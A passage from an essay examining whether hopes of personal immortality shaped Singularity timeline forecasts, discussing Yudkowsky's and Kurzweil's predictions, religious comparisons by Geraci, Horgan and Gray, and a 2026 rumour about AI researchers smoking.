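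The last of these is a change of mood, and the first is a young man's overconfidence. The second is a proper argument. Brain cells fire only about 200 times a second, so he thought the brain needs its enormous number of them to do in parallel what a fast chip can do one step at a time. This cut his estimate by "three or four orders of magnitude", a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, that brings the date forward by

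$$1.5 \times \log_2 1{,}000 \approx 15 \quad\text{to}\quad 1.5 \times \log_2 10{,}000 \approx 20 \text{ years.}$$

He had moved it by 17. Someone who had no fear of death, but who accepted the new estimate and thought hardware was the obstacle, would have made much the same change. He later rejected the assumption about hardware, telling Horgan that nobody can time AI by the growth of computing power because AI is a software problem.

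Yudkowsky meant the years 2005 and 2010 in *The Plan to Singularity* as deadlines for outracing nanotechnology, not as forecasts. Critics sometimes wrongly count them among his failed predictions.

Yudkowsky's real forecasts were still poor. In October 2001 he put a 90% probability on the Singularity arriving between 2005 and 2020, or between 2005 and 2025 if nobody organized a push for it. He called planning for 2050 absurd and added, "I expose myself to the test of fire." Three months later he named 2008 to 2015 as the likeliest years. Nobody had built a superintelligence by 2020 or by 2025. He had abandoned 2025 as ridiculously late, but it was a much better guess than the earlier date he replaced it with.

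Such a record is a good reason to discount his confidence, whatever caused it. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post about how much others should rely on his judgement, criticizes his early views without guessing at his motives. It argues that nobody in the early or mid-2000s could reasonably have been very confident in a fast AI takeoff, because the arguments for one still had significant gaps.

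The best evidence that hope did not control his forecasts is that he later decided a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and still expected one. If he had believed in it only because it would save his life, he should have lost interest at that point. But he may have had other wishes, such as living at the turning point of history, which a catastrophe would satisfy as well as a paradise would.

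### The Rapture of the nerds

Many American evangelicals believe in the Rapture, when Christ will take living believers up to heaven so that they never die. People usually trace the joke that the Singularity is "the Rapture for nerds" to Ken MacLeod's science-fiction novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), though "Rapture of the nerds" became the common form. The joke compares the two because in both, people escape death by being alive when the event happens.

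Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison in earnest in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. He found that Moravec and Kurzweil shared several themes with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The writers feel trapped in a world that is badly wrong, expect a new one to replace it, and expect to live there in purified bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the problem is mostly the limits of the human body. Geraci also argued that such promises help to win prestige and money for research. His account explains well why the story appeals to people, but we can't use it to judge whether or when a computer will outthink them.

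In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, Horgan attacked the Singularity movement by comparing it to religion. He called it a "cult" and its annual conference "a revival meeting for the faithful". He granted that intelligent people believe in the Singularity, but replied that intelligent Catholics believe in resurrection. His reply refutes the argument that intelligent believers must be right, but it doesn't show that their belief is false.

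Horgan's better objections are about science rather than religion. Kurzweil had argued that people could copy the brain's design because the compressed genome contains only about 50 million bytes. Horgan replied that neuroscientists and geneticists kept finding deeper layers of complexity, and that medicine had gained little from the human genome ten years after its first draft. He was largely right about medicine. The brain's complexity turned out to matter less for AI, because engineers made rapid progress without copying the brain in detail.

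The British philosopher John Gray was more careful. Reviewing Kurzweil and Grossman's second health guide in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that the Singularity "echoes apocalyptic myths" in which a world-transforming event interrupts history. He also found older versions of Kurzweil's ideas in the French Jesuit Teilhard de Chardin, who thought that matter was evolving towards a single conscious universe, and the British crystallographer J. D. Bernal, who imagined that humanity might eventually turn into light. But Gray wrote that these similarities "do not invalidate Kurzweil's arguments", and he stayed agnostic about the science.

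He did find one place where religious thinking affects the reasoning. Kurzweil wrote that evolution moves "inexorably" towards a conception of God and that the universe's purpose is greater intelligence. In Darwin's theory, evolution has no goal. This matters for the dates because Kurzweil presents the growth of computing as the latest stage of an acceleration that began with life. If evolution has no goal, its having produced clever animals is no reason to expect computers to keep improving, and the case has to rest on chips, funding and engineers.

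The Kenyon Review took the comparison further, describing the Singularity as an all-knowing and ever-present God with Kurzweil as its prophet. It added that death is gone, "as it must be in any thoroughly religious vision of the ...". But religion and medicine both promise to defeat death and disease because people have always wanted that. People prayed for protection from smallpox long before there was a vaccine, and the vaccine still worked. They also told stories about flying before they built aeroplanes.

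A commenter under *AI timeline predictions* suggested putting the forecasts in the same class as predictions of the Second Coming, which would count against them because those predictions have all failed so far. Another called this "reference class tennis", meaning that people pick whichever class gives the answer they already expect, and said the right response to unreliable experts was to widen one's range of dates in both directions. Others proposed grouping AI with nuclear fusion and space colonies, which always seem to be decades away, or with electricity and artificial fertilizer, which did bring abundance. The religious class fits worst, because a believer can't build part of the Second Coming to see whether it works, whereas AI researchers have been testing partial successes since the 1950s.

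Yudkowsky saw the problem early and made a rule about it. In the *Principles*, he defined the Singularity as a "natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event". Anyone who thought it was also Armageddon could say so once but should not bring it up again. A religious motive was acceptable as long as it did not affect the engineering. He distinguished technology, which gets a result when you press a button, from magic, which gets one when you chant a spell. He also rejected the idea that the Singularity was destined, because it would happen only if people made it happen.

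The rule protects Yudkowsky from Gray's objection, since he did not claim that the universe was on his side. But it doesn't answer Geraci, who wrote about what draws people to the idea. The same document calls the greatest hope "Apotheosis", which means becoming a god. Yudkowsky wanted a strict rule partly because he expected "a lot of loonies" once the public heard about the Singularity.

### Fathers, mortgages and cigarettes

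There is good evidence that some believers had personal reasons to want an early date. Horgan quotes a New York Times report that Kurzweil intends to live for hundreds of years and "resurrect the dead, including his own father". That hope is a very strong motive, and it is a reason to give less weight to Kurzweil's bare assurance that the technology will come in time, but it has no bearing on his curves of technological progress. Horgan also wondered whether Kurzweil still believed any of it or was just selling books and supplements. The two suspicions weaken each other, because if Kurzweil was only selling, he was not deceiving himself.

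Wanting an early Singularity doesn't always lead someone to predict one. When Yudkowsky moved his date to 2008, Jim Fehlinger, a computer programmer, wrote to the list with a "Hooray!" and compared each date with his own life (Fehlinger (2001), in *What's in store for 2008?*). He would be 83 in 2035, which would be "a stretch". The year 2025 was more comfortable, and 2008 would come before he had paid off his mortgage. But after going through what he expected of chips, networks and medicine by 2008, he concluded that he just didn't see it happening, though he said he would love to be surprised.

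The evidence about motives includes an odd claim that Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, made on American television in October 2026. He said that "so many researchers have started smoking" to show one another how much they believe in AI. The implication was that AI will cure cancer before they get it. Sankar called this "mass psychosis" and said that many people in Silicon Valley had filled a God-shaped hole with "the machine god of AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

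Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir's CTO claims AI researchers are smoking*, notes that Sankar cited no evidence. Sankar also criticizes AI safety advocates and accuses some of them of belonging to a doomsday cult, so he is not a neutral source. A headline on TechSpot's site later stated as fact that some AI researchers were taking up smoking. The closest thing to confirmation comes from Avi Schiffmann, who runs a company that makes a wearable AI device. He told Business Insider that by the time you get lung cancer, "our AI robots are supposed to have cured that". But he is a start-up founder, and the same article said that some founders smoke partly because it helps them network.

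Even if the rumour were true, it would fit badly with a hope of living forever. Cancer causes only about a third of the deaths from smoking in the United States, and most of the rest come from heart and lung disease. Someone who expects to live for centuries if he can reach the 2030s has more to lose from a heart attack than someone who expects a normal lifespan. The futurist Peter Diamandis, who expects this, advises people not to die "from something stupid" before 2030.
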